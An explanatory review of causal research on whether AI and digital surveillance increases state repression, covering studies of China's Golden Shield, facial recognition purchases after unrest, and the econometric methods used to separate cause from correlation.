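# Does AI surveillance increase state repression? The causal evidence

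## The causal question and why it is hard to answer

AI surveillance uses software to automatically identify people, track them or predict what they will do. Facial recognition, the best-known form, compares a face on camera with stored identity photographs and returns a name. Digital surveillance is a wider category that also includes cameras without such software, population databases, ID tracking and internet monitoring. Democracies and dictatorships use AI and other digital surveillance, and Chinese companies sell both widely. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese policing platforms between 2008 and 2019.

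Many of the governments that run AI surveillance systems also practise repression, meaning state coercion, or the threat of it, used to stop or punish political opposition. The systems may make these governments more repressive, but a government that already intended to repress its critics would also want surveillance. Surveillance and repression would be correlated in either case. In 2020 Greitens called the rigorous evidence on what Chinese platforms do outside China "thin to nonexistent". Researchers have since tried to produce better evidence, and the strength of each study depends on its identification, the argument that its estimate is a causal effect and not merely an association.

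### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI surveillance increases repression may mean that it leads the state to coerce more individuals. Police who can identify people by their faces detain or threaten people they would otherwise have missed. This is targeted repression, which falls on identified individuals rather than whole groups or crowds. Testing the claim requires records of what happened to people, such as counts of political arrests by place and year, or case files that show how the police found someone. The arrests have to be political, because a city that uses cameras to catch more burglars has more arrests but no more repression.

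The claim that AI surveillance increases repression may also mean that it reduces protest. To test this, a researcher needs counts of strikes, marches and sit-ins, collected the same way before and after the system is introduced, and some reason to think the counts would have been higher without it.

The most ambitious claim is that surveillance causes autocratization, which is a decline in a country's democratic institutions or the hardening of an existing autocracy. County arrest records cannot establish this. The evidence has to cover entire countries over many years and show whether elections stay competitive, courts stay independent and newspapers stay free.

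More arrests, less protest and a less democratic regime can each occur without the others. Police may arrest more activists and provoke more protest by doing so. Protest may die down with hardly an arrest. A country may also use facial recognition against demonstrators while its elections and courts carry on much as before. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines this last possibility, treating authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any regime. It compares six AI systems in six countries, including an American network of licence-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese police platform. In democracies and autocracies alike, it finds features that enable repression, such as weak human oversight and administrative data pooled for police use. The study is good evidence of how such systems can serve repression, but it can't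 show how much repression they add because it includes no places without them.

### What facial recognition adds to cameras and informants

Police have always had ways of watching people. An informant can report what a neighbour says in private, which a street camera can't, but an informant covers few people and may lie out of spite or for money. An ordinary camera records everyone who passes, but someone who knows their faces has to watch the footage to identify them.

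AI surveillance software can turn a photograph of a crowd into a list of names, trace one person's movements through weeks of footage, or alert police when someone on a watchlist enters a railway station. Police could do all of this before, but it was slow and took many officers. Officers are still needed to confront people in person. Sania and colleagues identify the main change as the lower cost and labour of sustained surveillance, while Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point to speed, scale and the capacity to adapt. Police hiring in China is consistent with this account. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that public security agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff and shifted towards higher-skilled desk jobs.

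If governments were once held back mainly by not knowing who their opponents were, easier identification should make targeted repression more attractive. Xu Xu (2020) tests this theory on Chinese counties in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* But facial recognition comes with better cameras, linked databases and new staff, so an effect that a study attributes to it may be due to the databases.

### Two towns

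The effect of cameras on arrests in a town is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the number of arrests that took place with the cameras and Y(0) is the number that would have taken place in the same town and year if the police had not bought them. Y(0) is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. The records for a town with cameras contain only Y(1). In *Generalized Synthetic Control Method*, Yiqing Xu (2017) therefore treats causal inference as a problem of forecasting missing data.

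The obvious way to fill the gap, looking at a town that has no cameras, can go badly wrong, as an invented example shows. Easton and Weston are towns of the same size. Suppose cameras have no effect, and police in both towns arrest two people at every protest. In year 1 each town has 10 protests. Then a factory in Easton stops paying wages, and protests there increase. At the end of year 2 Easton's police buy a facial recognition system. Weston stays quiet, and its police buy nothing.

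| | Easton: protests | Easton: arrests | Weston: protests | Weston: arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Year 3 (Easton has cameras) | 40 | 80 | 10 | 20 |

A researcher who arrives in year 3 finds four times as many protests and four times as many arrests in the town with cameras, but the cameras caused neither difference. The protests came first and led the police to order the cameras, which is reverse causality. The same protests, which began with the wage dispute, also led the police to arrest more people, so the arrests and the cameras had a common cause.

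A researcher who has counts of protests can easily control for the common cause by comparing arrests per protest. Easton's police made two arrests per protest both before and after the cameras, the same as Weston's. But where the state censors the press, researchers often have arrest records and no protest counts. They then cannot control for the common cause, and 80 arrests against 20 looks like a large effect of the cameras.

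The error can also make the cameras look more effective than they are. Suppose the factory pays what it owes in year 3 and Easton's protests fall from 30 back to 10. An analyst who makes this error would credit the cameras with the drop of 20 protests, which the payment caused.

Real purchases follow Easton's pattern. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese localities bought more facial recognition after episodes of unrest, so they did not directly compare purchases with later unrest. Between countries, other factors could drive both adoption and repression. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms. High crime could by itself lead to more police and more arrests. A government drawing closer to Beijing could be moving away from competitive elections for reasons unrelated to cameras.

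### Three ways to estimate the missing figure

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places that received a system with the change in places that did not. This removes lasting differences between places and shocks that affect every place equally. For example, it would remove a constant gap of 30 arrests a year between Easton and Weston, or 15 arrests added to both by a national crackdown. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the system, both sets of places would have changed by the same amount. Easton violates this assumption. Its arrests rose by 20 between years 2 and 3 while Weston's did not rise, so the method estimates 20 extra arrests when the true effect is zero. The problem is visible in the earlier years, because Easton's arrests had already climbed 40 above Weston's before anyone bought a camera. Researchers therefore check whether the places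 followed parallel trends before the purchase. This check is useful but cannot prove the assumption, since trends can diverge at the moment of purchase.

Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* that the parallel trends assumption also fails when past outcomes affect present treatment. Police buying cameras after a bad year is a clear example. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed 49 articles from three leading political science journals. A few showed clear signs that trends were not parallel. Most had too little data to rule out that a modest departure from parallel trends had produced the result, and only a small minority met the reanalysis's standard for high credibility. Another problem arises when a system reaches places in waves. The usual regression then uses early recipients as a comparison group for late ones, and gives a biased estimate if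 the effect on the early recipients is still growing. Newer estimators avoid this problem, and in most of the 49 articles they gave results broadly similar to the original ones, but with more uncertainty.

An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation that changes the cause and affects the outcome only through it. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad 2016) uses rain, the classic example in this field, to test whether protest leads to repression. People are less willing to march in the rain, while orders to repress do not depend on the weather. Suppose that 100 dry days bring 10 protests and 20 arrests, and 100 wet days bring 6 protests and 12 arrests. Rain has removed 4 protests and 8 arrests, so each protest leads to about 2 arrests. A wage dispute or a new police chief cannot have distorted this figure, because neither causes rain. The estimate depends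 on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that rain changes arrests only by changing protest. If rain also keeps patrols indoors, the reduced patrols account for some of the 8 missing arrests. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* applies this objection to weather instruments in general. Scholars have used weather to isolate the effects of many different causes, and each use is evidence of another way weather might affect the outcome. Mellon lists 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction. An instrument for surveillance itself is harder to find, because it must lead some towns to buy cameras for reasons unrelated to politics.

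Generalized synthetic control predicts, from untreated countries, how a treated country would have developed without treatment. It is meant for cases where parallel trends look implausible. Yiqing Xu assumes that all countries face the same few underlying shocks, such as a fall in oil prices or a wave of uprisings abroad, but respond to them with different strength. Leaving aside measured characteristics and noise, the outcome without treatment is

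Y(0) = λ × f

where f is the size of the shock in a given year and λ is the country's sensitivity to it. The researcher estimates the shocks from countries that never received the system, then works out the buyer's sensitivity from its record before the purchase. Multiplying the two gives a forecast for the years after the purchase, and the gap between the forecast and the actual outcome is the estimated effect. Say that a shock raises a repression score by 1 point in the typical untreated country, and that the buyer has always moved twice as far. The forecast is a rise of 2. If the score in fact rises by 2.5, the researcher puts the effect at 0.5, where difference-in-differences would have put it at 1.5.

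However, this method relies on more assumptions. It needs a long run of data from before the purchase, and it assumes that all the countries face the same shocks and that each country's response to them doesn't change over time. It cannot adjust for a coup in one country that brings both a crackdown and a camera contract. Xu also warns that the method still produces forecasts when the untreated countries look nothing like the buyer. In that situation, the older synthetic control method may fail to produce a comparison, which alerts the user to the problem.

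### When fewer arrests can mean more control

Arrests and protests, which the examples so far have treated as measures of control, can fall whether control tightens or loosens. Suppose that cameras do work, and that police in Weston, who used to face 10 protests and make 20 arrests a year, buy a system. They identify eight organisers, visit them at home and hint at consequences for their children's schooling. The next year Weston has 2 protests and 4 arrests. It could have reached the same figures without cameras if the council had dealt with the complaints behind the protests. The recorded number of protests could also fall as far if people marched as before but censors removed most of the reports. The statistics would look alike in all three cases, but Weston would have become freer only in the second.

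The visits to the organisers are preventive repression, meaning repression applied before a protest or other challenge takes place. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2021) argue that digital technology has its main effect at this stage, and that human rights scholars have focused too much on what happens afterwards. The worst violence tends to come when a state reacts to a crowd that has already gathered. A state that keeps the crowd from gathering will shoot and arrest fewer protesters, so its human rights record appears to improve. In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu (2022) suggest that such prevention may partly explain why torture and political killings have declined worldwide, alongside better law and changing norms, though this would be hard to test.

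Protests that take place are a skewed sample as well. Ritter and Conrad reason that people who march in spite of curfews, surveillance and preventive arrests are the most determined, and that a government which has already failed to stop them may repress again or give way. In the rainfall study, which covered African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and American states from 1974 to 1995, protest led to more repression only where governments were unlikely to repress preventively. Ritter and Conrad found no significant link where prevention was likely, but this does not show that those governments tolerated dissent, since they were likely to have repressed it before any protest began.

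Control can grow even when there is no coercion to measure. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue from Chinese evidence that people under constant monitoring regulate themselves and monitor one another, and that the effect fades as they get used to being watched. The period a study covers may therefore matter a good deal. Arrests could rise while police pursue people they could not identify before, then fall once people change their behavior to avoid arrest. Two careful researchers, one studying the first year and the other the fifth, could then report effects with opposite signs for the same process.

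A fall in protests or arrests is ambiguous on its own but easier to interpret alongside other evidence. If protests fall while security budgets rise and police detain more people before sensitive dates, the state appears to be preventing protest, whereas higher wages and a shrinking police force suggest that people are more content. Surveys can help if respondents feel safe enough to answer honestly.

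### What different theories lead one to expect

Many scholars expect AI to strengthen autocrats. Dragu and Lupu make the argument most precisely, using a game-theoretic model, which is a mathematical account of choices that depend on one another. In the model, a government decides how much effort to put into preventing opposition groups from mobilising, and an opposition group decides how much to put into organising. New technology makes both easier, but the two effects don't cancel out because each side reacts differently to the other. The government finds more prevention worthwhile when the opposition organises more, while the opposition finds organising less worthwhile when the government does more prevention. As a result, preventive repression rises, and so does the probability that the government stops the opposition before it can mobilise.

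Dragu and Lupu's logic is clear, but it rests on assumptions about an authoritarian government that acts before any crowd has formed. They do not estimate how large the effect is, and their argument is not a basis for predicting what would happen in a democracy with working courts.

Other scholars expect mixed effects that depend on institutions. Carrozza and colleagues start with China, where the case for AI-enabled control should be strongest, and note that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has deepened. They argue that surveillance makes organising harder but does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and lost land. It may also erode the trust on which the regime relies, and people who know they are watched may hide their views, making the state's data less reliable. Carrozza and colleagues see the greatest danger in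 countries that are already autocratizing and lack China's dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police, because these governments can buy surveillance capacity more or less off the shelf that they could not have built themselves.

When dissent and surveillance rise together, we cannot observe how much dissent there would have been without the cameras, and it might have risen faster. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Beraja and colleagues find that autocrats gain from AI, but they explicitly decline to call it the main reason for China's political stability.

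The two camps disagree most directly about how to interpret Chinese protests. Carrozza and colleagues point to the 2022 movement against COVID lockdowns, which ended in open criticism of the central leadership despite heavy censorship. Dragu and Lupu observe that most Chinese protests are small, brief and aimed at local officials, which is roughly what one would expect if the state were successfully preventing anything larger. The number of protests alone is consistent with both interpretations. Data on how large protests grow, how long they last and whom they target would better distinguish between the two. Testing the claim that institutions determine the outcome requires comparing countries that bought similar systems but had courts, parties and newspapers of very different strength at the time.

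## China's Golden Shield: arrests and police spending

Xu Xu tests the claim about individuals directly, by counting political prisoners. In the *American Journal of Political Science*, Xu examines whether Chinese counties that received a national police surveillance system earlier than others went on to spend more on security and imprison more activists. The system, the Golden Shield Project, consisted mostly of databases, ID checks and street cameras, with little AI, so the results are evidence about digital surveillance. They apply to AI surveillance only to the extent that facial recognition does the same job of identifying the government's opponents for police.

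### Why better information might mean more arrests

In Xu's theory, people who expect punishment for disloyalty hide it, so a dictator can't tell who would organise an uprising and who only complains. Xu divides discontented citizens into radicals, who are likely to start a protest, and moderates, who might join one. Both groups must take part for a protest to be able to endanger the regime.

The ruler can respond with targeted repression or with co-optation, which means buying support with benefits. Paying off radicals one by one works badly because they demand a lot and neither side can trust the other. The ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed, and the radical may take the money and protest anyway. Clinics, schools and pensions for everybody are a better use of money. The ruler can provide them without information about individuals, and they keep moderates from protesting, so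 the radicals have no crowd to lead.

A hypothetical county has 1,000 discontented people, 10 of them radicals. Benefits for all 1,000 cost 100 yuan a head, or 100,000 yuan in total, and each detention costs 2,000 yuan. If police know exactly whom to detain, they spend 20,000 yuan, so repression is cheaper than benefits. If only one in ten detainees is a radical, police have to detain 100 people to catch all 10, which costs 200,000 yuan, and benefits are cheaper. The two cost the same when one in five detainees is a radical. Surveillance makes police more accurate, and in Xu's theory a ruler whose police become accurate enough will replace general benefits with arrests.

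The theory predicts more targeted repression and less spending on things that benefit everybody. The second prediction is more distinctive, because if autocrats monitored the internet mainly to learn what people want, welfare spending should go up where unrest is developing.

Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income, but offers a Venezuelan case as a sign that it applies more widely. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and circulated their names through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program. Economists later found that these voters' earnings fell by 5%. Venezuela is an oil state, though, so it falls outside the limits Xu sets.

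In the test, Xu treats each Chinese county as a small state. County leaders' careers depend on keeping order, and they divide a limited budget among police, welfare, schools and farming.

### What the police built

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, proposed the Golden Shield in 1998. The central government began funding it in 2001, and the first phase ended in 2005. A local platform stored residents' photographs, ID numbers, addresses and households, and connected to similar databases across the country. Police kept a separate list of people they regarded as a threat to stability. Hotels, internet cafés, airports and ticket offices had terminals that read ID cards. When a listed petitioner (someone who takes a complaint to higher authorities) booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. Other modules searched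 websites and social media for keywords, and police could use them to trace a post to its author or to add fake posts to a discussion.

The second phase put cameras on the streets, starting with pilots known as the 3111 Initiative. Police later began adding facial recognition to the cameras. Xu's main source on facial recognition is a BBC report from December 2017, the last year in the data. For most of the period, then, software matched ID numbers against a list and keywords against web pages, while officers had to watch the camera footage themselves.

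### Police spending after the first phase

Xu inferred which places had finished the first phase from awards the ministry gave in 2006 to about 40 prefecture-level police bureaus for excellent work on it. Xu assumes these prefectures finished by 2005 and some 280 others finished later. The outcome is what each county spent on police, prosecutors and courts, in about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. These budgets exclude the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government mostly paid for, so buying the system does not itself raise measured spending.

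Using difference-in-differences, Xu estimated that counties in the award-winning prefectures spent 11.6% more on security after 2005 than they otherwise would have. But counties already under pressure to repress may have finished the Golden Shield sooner, so Xu also estimated a lagged-outcome model, which in effect compares counties that spent the same amount the year before. The estimated effect fell to 3.6%.

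Xu reads the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Suppose a county spent 80 before it got the system while its neighbour spent 100, and a year later the gap had narrowed to 10. Difference-in-differences assumes the gap would have stayed at 20, so it attributes a rise of 10 to the system. The lagged-outcome model allows gaps to close on their own. If a quarter of any gap closes each year, this one would have shrunk to 15 anyway, and the system accounts for only 5. Difference-in-differences therefore overstates the effect if gaps do close on their own, and the lagged-outcome model understates it if they persist.

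*A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) proves that this relationship holds even without the linear model that textbooks assume. However, the true effect lies between the two estimates only if one of the two assumptions is correct, and which estimate is larger depends on whether the county with the system started out spending more or less than the other. If it had spent 120 at first and the gap had then widened from 20 to 30, difference-in-differences would give 10 and the lagged-outcome model 15.

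Xu's lower estimate, 3.6%, probably understates the total effect. It comes from the lagged-outcome model, in which about three quarters of any change in spending carries over into the next year, so it covers only the effect added in one year. By the second year, the total would be about 6.3%. That is close to Xu's third estimate, 6.9%, which comes from trajectory balancing. This method weights the counties without a finished system so that, taken together, their past spending follows the same path as that of the counties with one.

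The awards are the weakest part of the design. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between bureaus, including any that come from award winners having always been keener than the rest. The results could still be biased if the winners became keener around 2005, or if the prize itself raised spending. The ministry gave the prizes in 2006, the year the spending gap opened, and a police chief with a national award is well placed to ask the county for a larger budget. Xu replies that spending in the two groups followed similar paths before 2006, and that a test on earlier years found no difference in trend. This makes a slow-building difference unlikely but cannot rule out a change that came with the award. The data also stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase ended.

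The awards could also bias the estimate downwards. A bureau could finish on time without winning a prize, so some of the comparison counties may have had a complete system. Others had a partial one, because the Golden Shield had been running since 2003.

Another objection is that security budgets also pay for catching and trying thieves. Xu answers that Chinese police are better trained and equipped to control protests than to fight crime, but a county could still have spent the extra money on fighting burglary. Xu accepts that spending measures investment in the capacity to repress, not repression itself, and so examines prisoners in the second half of the study.

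### Political prisoners in the camera pilots

The prisoner data come from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a United States government body. Its database of people detained in China for political reasons draws on lists from human rights organisations. Xu started with 5,007 detentions between 2006 and 2017 and kept the 4,531 with complete information. About 82% of these were for offences such as association, speech and spreading information.

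The 3111 pilots began working in three waves. The first, in 2008, covered about 50 counties and districts in four cities. The second, in 2010, added about 130 in another 22 cities, and the third, in 2012, added a further 470. Xu compared the change in the number of recorded prisoners in these places with the change in the roughly 2,200 counties that were never pilots.

| | Difference-in-differences | Lagged-outcome model |
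|---|---|---|
| First phase: security spending | +11.6% | +3.6% |
| Camera pilots: prisoners per county per year | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| Camera pilots, without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang | +0.109 | +0.042 |

The average county had 0.13 recorded prisoners a year, so an extra 0.095 is an increase of nearly three quarters, though Xu calls it almost a doubling. That is one more recorded prisoner a year for every ten or eleven pilot counties, or about 63 a year across all the pilots. Xu left Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang out of some estimates because police there arrest far more activists than elsewhere, which alone could have produced the result. The effect remained, though the lower estimate halved.

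More than five in six county-years in the data have no prisoners, while one county had 256 over the whole period. Ordinary regression fits such counts poorly, so Xu repeated the analysis with models designed for them and reached the same conclusion.

The list of arrests is certainly incomplete, but that would not matter much if the share missing stayed constant. If outsiders hear of half the arrests in a county every year, the proportional change is still right. The estimated effect would be too high if the missing share shrank in the pilot counties as the cameras arrived. This could have happened because more of the pilots were in cities, where activists may have found it easier to publicise arrests as social media spread. Recorded arrests would then rise faster there even if police behaved no differently. Xu removed the 10.6% of arrests that involved online activity, and the effect remained.

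The list also omits much of what the Golden Shield did, because it excludes preventive repression that does not lead to imprisonment, such as officers turning a petitioner back at the station. The true effect on coercion may therefore be larger than the estimate. The data also do not record how the police found each person, so they cannot show that a camera contributed to a given arrest.

Reverse causality is less of a worry here than in the award study. The ministry and the provinces chose pilots in every province to demonstrate the cameras to the rest of the country, and Xu found no correlation between past political arrests and selection. It would also be useful to check past protests, since Beraja and colleagues found that in later years Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest.

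Xi Jinping's rise to power is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. He took power in late 2012, the year in which the largest wave of pilots was finished. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes growing suppression of civil rights as the most significant change in Chinese politics and society from then until 2020. Xu's method removes any increase in arrests that was the same everywhere, but a campaign against lawyers, activists and independent organisations would fall hardest on places that had many of them. If the pilots did, their arrests would have risen faster after 2012 with or without cameras. Xu shows that arrests in the 2012 pilots and the other counties had moved almost identically before then, which is reassuring but can't rule out the effect of a shock in 2012 itself. The first two waves were finished before Xi took power, so they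 could help separate the effect of surveillance from that of the change of leader, although they contain only about 180 counties.

By 2017 the average number of prisoners in the pilot counties and the other counties had converged. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but says the data are not enough to test either idea. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the cameras to every other county and police ran further camera programmes, including one for rural areas. In that case the gap between them would close even if cameras were still raising arrests everywhere. It would also close if the crackdown had ended.

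### Do the staggered pilots distort the estimate?

Xu's regression could be biased because the pilots started in waves, so early recipients serve as a comparison group for late ones. Econometricians worked out this problem mostly after the study appeared. Suppose cameras lead to one extra arrest in their first year, two in the second and three in the third. Between 2011 and 2012, extra arrests rise from 4 to 5 in a 2008 pilot and from 0 to 1 in a 2012 pilot. Both rise by one, so this comparison puts the effect of the new cameras at zero, even though cameras caused all of these arrests. With enough such comparisons, the regression estimate can be negative even when every true effect is positive. Newer estimators avoid this by comparing recipients only with places that do not yet have the system.

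In Xu's data the distortion is likely to be small, because the roughly 77% of counties that never became pilots provide clean comparisons. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 staggered estimates from 116 economics papers. Between 12% and 15% changed sign under a newer estimator, but much of this was noise, since only 3% to 4% both changed sign and differed significantly from the original estimate. Under one of the two newer methods, sign changes were rarer in studies where more places never received the treatment. That share averaged only 40% in Hull's sample, compared with about 77% in Xu's data.

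However, the more demanding of Hull's two methods had standard errors 40% larger on average. Xu's estimate of 0.095 is 3.4 times its standard error. If the standard error grew by 40% and the estimate stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 2.4, still above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

Chiu and colleagues consider violations of parallel trends a greater danger than staggered timing. They recommend a stricter test than checking whether earlier trends differed, because a study with little data often won't detect a difference. The test measures how much the gap between the two groups shifted from year to year before the treatment, then calculates how large later shifts would have to be, relative to the earlier ones, to explain away the result. In a study of Asian American candidates and campaign donations, they would have to be 2.5 times as large.

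Xu's article is not one of the 49 that Chiu and colleagues reanalysed. Nobody seems to have published this test, or any other reanalysis, using Xu's data, although the files are public and the article has 159 citations in Scopus. The data would suit the test well because they include six years of prisoner counts before the 2012 wave.

### Slower growth in welfare and farm spending

Xu also predicted that general benefits would suffer. After the first phase, the average county in an award-winning prefecture spent about 29 million yuan more on security than expected, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Education spending showed no clear change. These figures are differences in spending growth, and Xu stresses that welfare spending did not fall in absolute terms.

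Xu's argument that police did not simply take money that would have gone to welfare is weak. Xu reasons that the losses would then equal the gain in security spending, but the losses, including a small one in education, total about 60% more. This difference is 16 million yuan, while the margin of error on the welfare estimate alone is about 23 million either way. The estimates are also in yuan, while the 11.6% is based on percentages. As Ding and Li note, the parallel trends assumption depends on the scale of measurement, so support for it on one scale does not carry over to the other.

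The evidence from the camera pilots is mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds, 4.7% less grain and 10.8% less oil crop output than expected, but Xu found no clear effect on welfare centres, beds in them or school enrolment. Xu uses the farm results to argue against the view that surveillance just makes government more efficient, so that less money buys the same welfare, because city cameras can hardly help officials target farm support. But it is also hard to see how city cameras would shrink a harvest, unless the county cut its farm budget because of them. The showcase counties may have been urbanising faster and building on their fields. Xu controls for land area, population and the size of the farming and industrial sectors, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

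### Whether the arrests prevent protest

In Xu's theory, rulers arrest radicals to stop protests, but the data contain no protest counts, so the study cannot show that the arrests worked. Evidence from communist Poland suggests that such arrests might not work. Hager and Krakowski digitised secret police records from 1949 to 1989 that give the number of agents in each municipality of Upper Silesia, an industrial region. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) reanalyses their data. More surveillance led to fewer individual acts of resistance, such as refusing to work on Saturdays, but to more group protest.

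Hager and Krakowski's instrumental variable was the number of local priests who secretly worked for the police, since these priests recruited other informants. The estimate is valid only if collaborating priests affected protest through surveillance alone. This may not hold in a country where the Catholic Church had great influence over its members. If the finding holds, it doesn't contradict Xu's, since a state can arrest more people and still face more protest. It would, however, weaken the assumption that better information helps a ruler prevent protests.

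*State surveillance and collective dissent* (Nandong) gives a theoretical reason why the crowd might form anyway. In the model, surveillance can create a climate of fear, because citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more. But where citizens have access to public information, surveillance also gives them an opportunity to coordinate and can amplify dissent. The difference between Poland and China may also lie in the method of surveillance. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) argues from a survey experiment with Chinese students that digital monitoring is less likely than human informants to damage trust and the regime's legitimacy. Polish police may have provoked resentment that Chinese police, working from databases, largely avoided.

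## Does unrest lead Chinese police to buy facial recognition?

Beraja and colleagues study purchases of facial recognition in 344 prefectures, while the system Xu studied used little AI. They find that police buy more facial recognition after unrest, but this result depends on how they counted unrest and purchases, and on whether something else caused both.

### How the study counts unrest

The counts of unrest come from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract the type, date and location of events from news articles around the world. Beraja and colleagues count three of GDELT's 20 broad categories of event as unrest: protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes; demands, for instance for aid or a change of policy; and threats, including threats to boycott. After leaving out national and international events, they found 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020.

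Only about a quarter of these events are protests and 45% are threats, so "unrest" in this study covers much more than street protests. The average prefecture has 2.4 events a quarter, but the standard deviation is 18.5 because a few prefectures have a great many events in a few quarters. The average is hard to reconcile with the total number of events, since 2.4 events in each of the 8,167 prefecture-quarters would make nearly 20,000. Different counting rules may explain the discrepancy.

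The Chinese state controls the press, so a news database could miss much of the unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest. Some scholars think the central government even finds these reports useful for learning what local officials would rather hide. The database's counts are also very similar to counts based on Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster.

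As with Xu's lists of prisoners, the gaps matter mainly if the share of events that goes unreported changes at the same time as purchases. For example, when a city prepares to host an international summit, journalists arrive and report more local disputes, and its police buy more equipment in the same months. Beraja and colleagues point out that protests, demands and threats differ in political sensitivity, yet all three give similar results. This is a weak check because the published standard deviations imply an average correlation of about 0.9 between the three counts, which makes them close to a single measure.

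Independent counts of protests that could settle the question are scarce. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, calls the China Dissent Monitor the last public database of grassroots protests in China, and it started only in 2022.

### How the study counts purchases

Beraja and colleagues used a Ministry of Finance database to collect 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels signed between 2013 and 2019. To identify purchases of facial recognition, they listed 7,837 Chinese firms that produce it and searched for contracts with them. The list includes specialists such as Yitu, hardware makers that also write AI software, such as Hikvision, and the AI units of large companies such as Baidu. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security buyers, less than 1% of the total. In one, from August 2018, a city police department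 in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the province's population.

The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by the central or provincial governments. This matters most in Xinjiang, where the provincial government issued almost 40% of the public security contracts. The data therefore understate how well equipped Xinjiang is, the region with the most invasive surveillance in China.

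### The quarter after unrest

Beraja and colleagues test whether a prefecture's public security agencies sign more facial recognition contracts than usual in the quarter after unrest was higher than usual. They look at the following quarter because a purchase takes time to arrange. They control for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country in a given quarter.

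Economic growth could increase both unrest and police purchases of facial recognition, by causing disputes over land and wages and raising local government revenue. The estimates therefore allow purchases to follow different paths over time in prefectures with different incomes, populations and tax revenues, and some also control for earlier purchases. Across the five versions, one standard deviation more unrest is associated with 0.196 to 0.205 standard deviations more purchases in the following quarter.

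If the outcome is the plain number of contracts, as the tables describe it, then 18.5 extra events go with about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. That is one more contract for every 27 events. The same arithmetic for each kind of unrest gives a different ranking from the standardised estimates:

| Kind of unrest | Share of events | Estimate in standard deviations | Extra events per extra contract |
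|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.20 | 27 |
| Protests | 25% | 0.15 | 9 |
| Demands | 30% | 0.12 | 12 |
| Threats | 45% | 0.20 | 14 |

Threats have the largest standardised estimate, but police buy more per protest than per threat, which makes sense if protests worry them more. The three kinds of unrest tend to rise and fall together, so the estimate in each of the lower rows includes some of the response to the other two.

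Police purchases of facial recognition were only slightly higher before unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it, and then declined. This timing supports the claim that unrest comes first. If police had been buying in anticipation of trouble, or if fast-growing cities were heading for more unrest and more purchases anyway, purchases would have climbed before the unrest.

A handful of prefectures may account for much of this estimate, because events are so bunched. Yuchtman, Beraja and colleagues (2023) have published their data and programs, so anyone can test this by leaving those prefectures out. Local police were also not the only ones deciding what to buy. In 2015 the central government launched a campaign called Sharp Eyes to extend video surveillance to all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. According to ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, the plan was for 250 model cities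 to spend 10 billion yuan on it. If the central government favoured cities with recent unrest, the purchases were still a response to unrest, but not one decided by local police alone. If it favoured fast-modernising cities that also had more disputes, the link between unrest and purchases is partly a coincidence, which the controls for income and revenue may not fully remove.

### Weather as the instrument

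To deal with common causes of this kind, Beraja and colleagues use the weather to find unrest that arises for reasons unrelated to police budgets. They start with 18 daily measurements, including rain, wind, fog, thunder and visibility, from 260 weather stations.

Weather alone barely predicted unrest. On most days in most prefectures nobody is about to protest, so the weather has no protest to affect. Beraja and colleagues therefore combined the weather with an indicator for days when unrest occurred in at least one other prefecture. On such days, people in many places may be ready to protest, and local weather can affect whether they do.

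Combining the 18 measurements with one another and with this marker produces hundreds of possible predictors, from which researchers could probably pick a set that gives the answer they wanted. To avoid this, the study used LASSO, a regression method that discards predictors that add little. It then added up the predicted unrest in each quarter and related the total to purchases in the next quarter. The estimate was 0.377, nearly twice the ordinary one.

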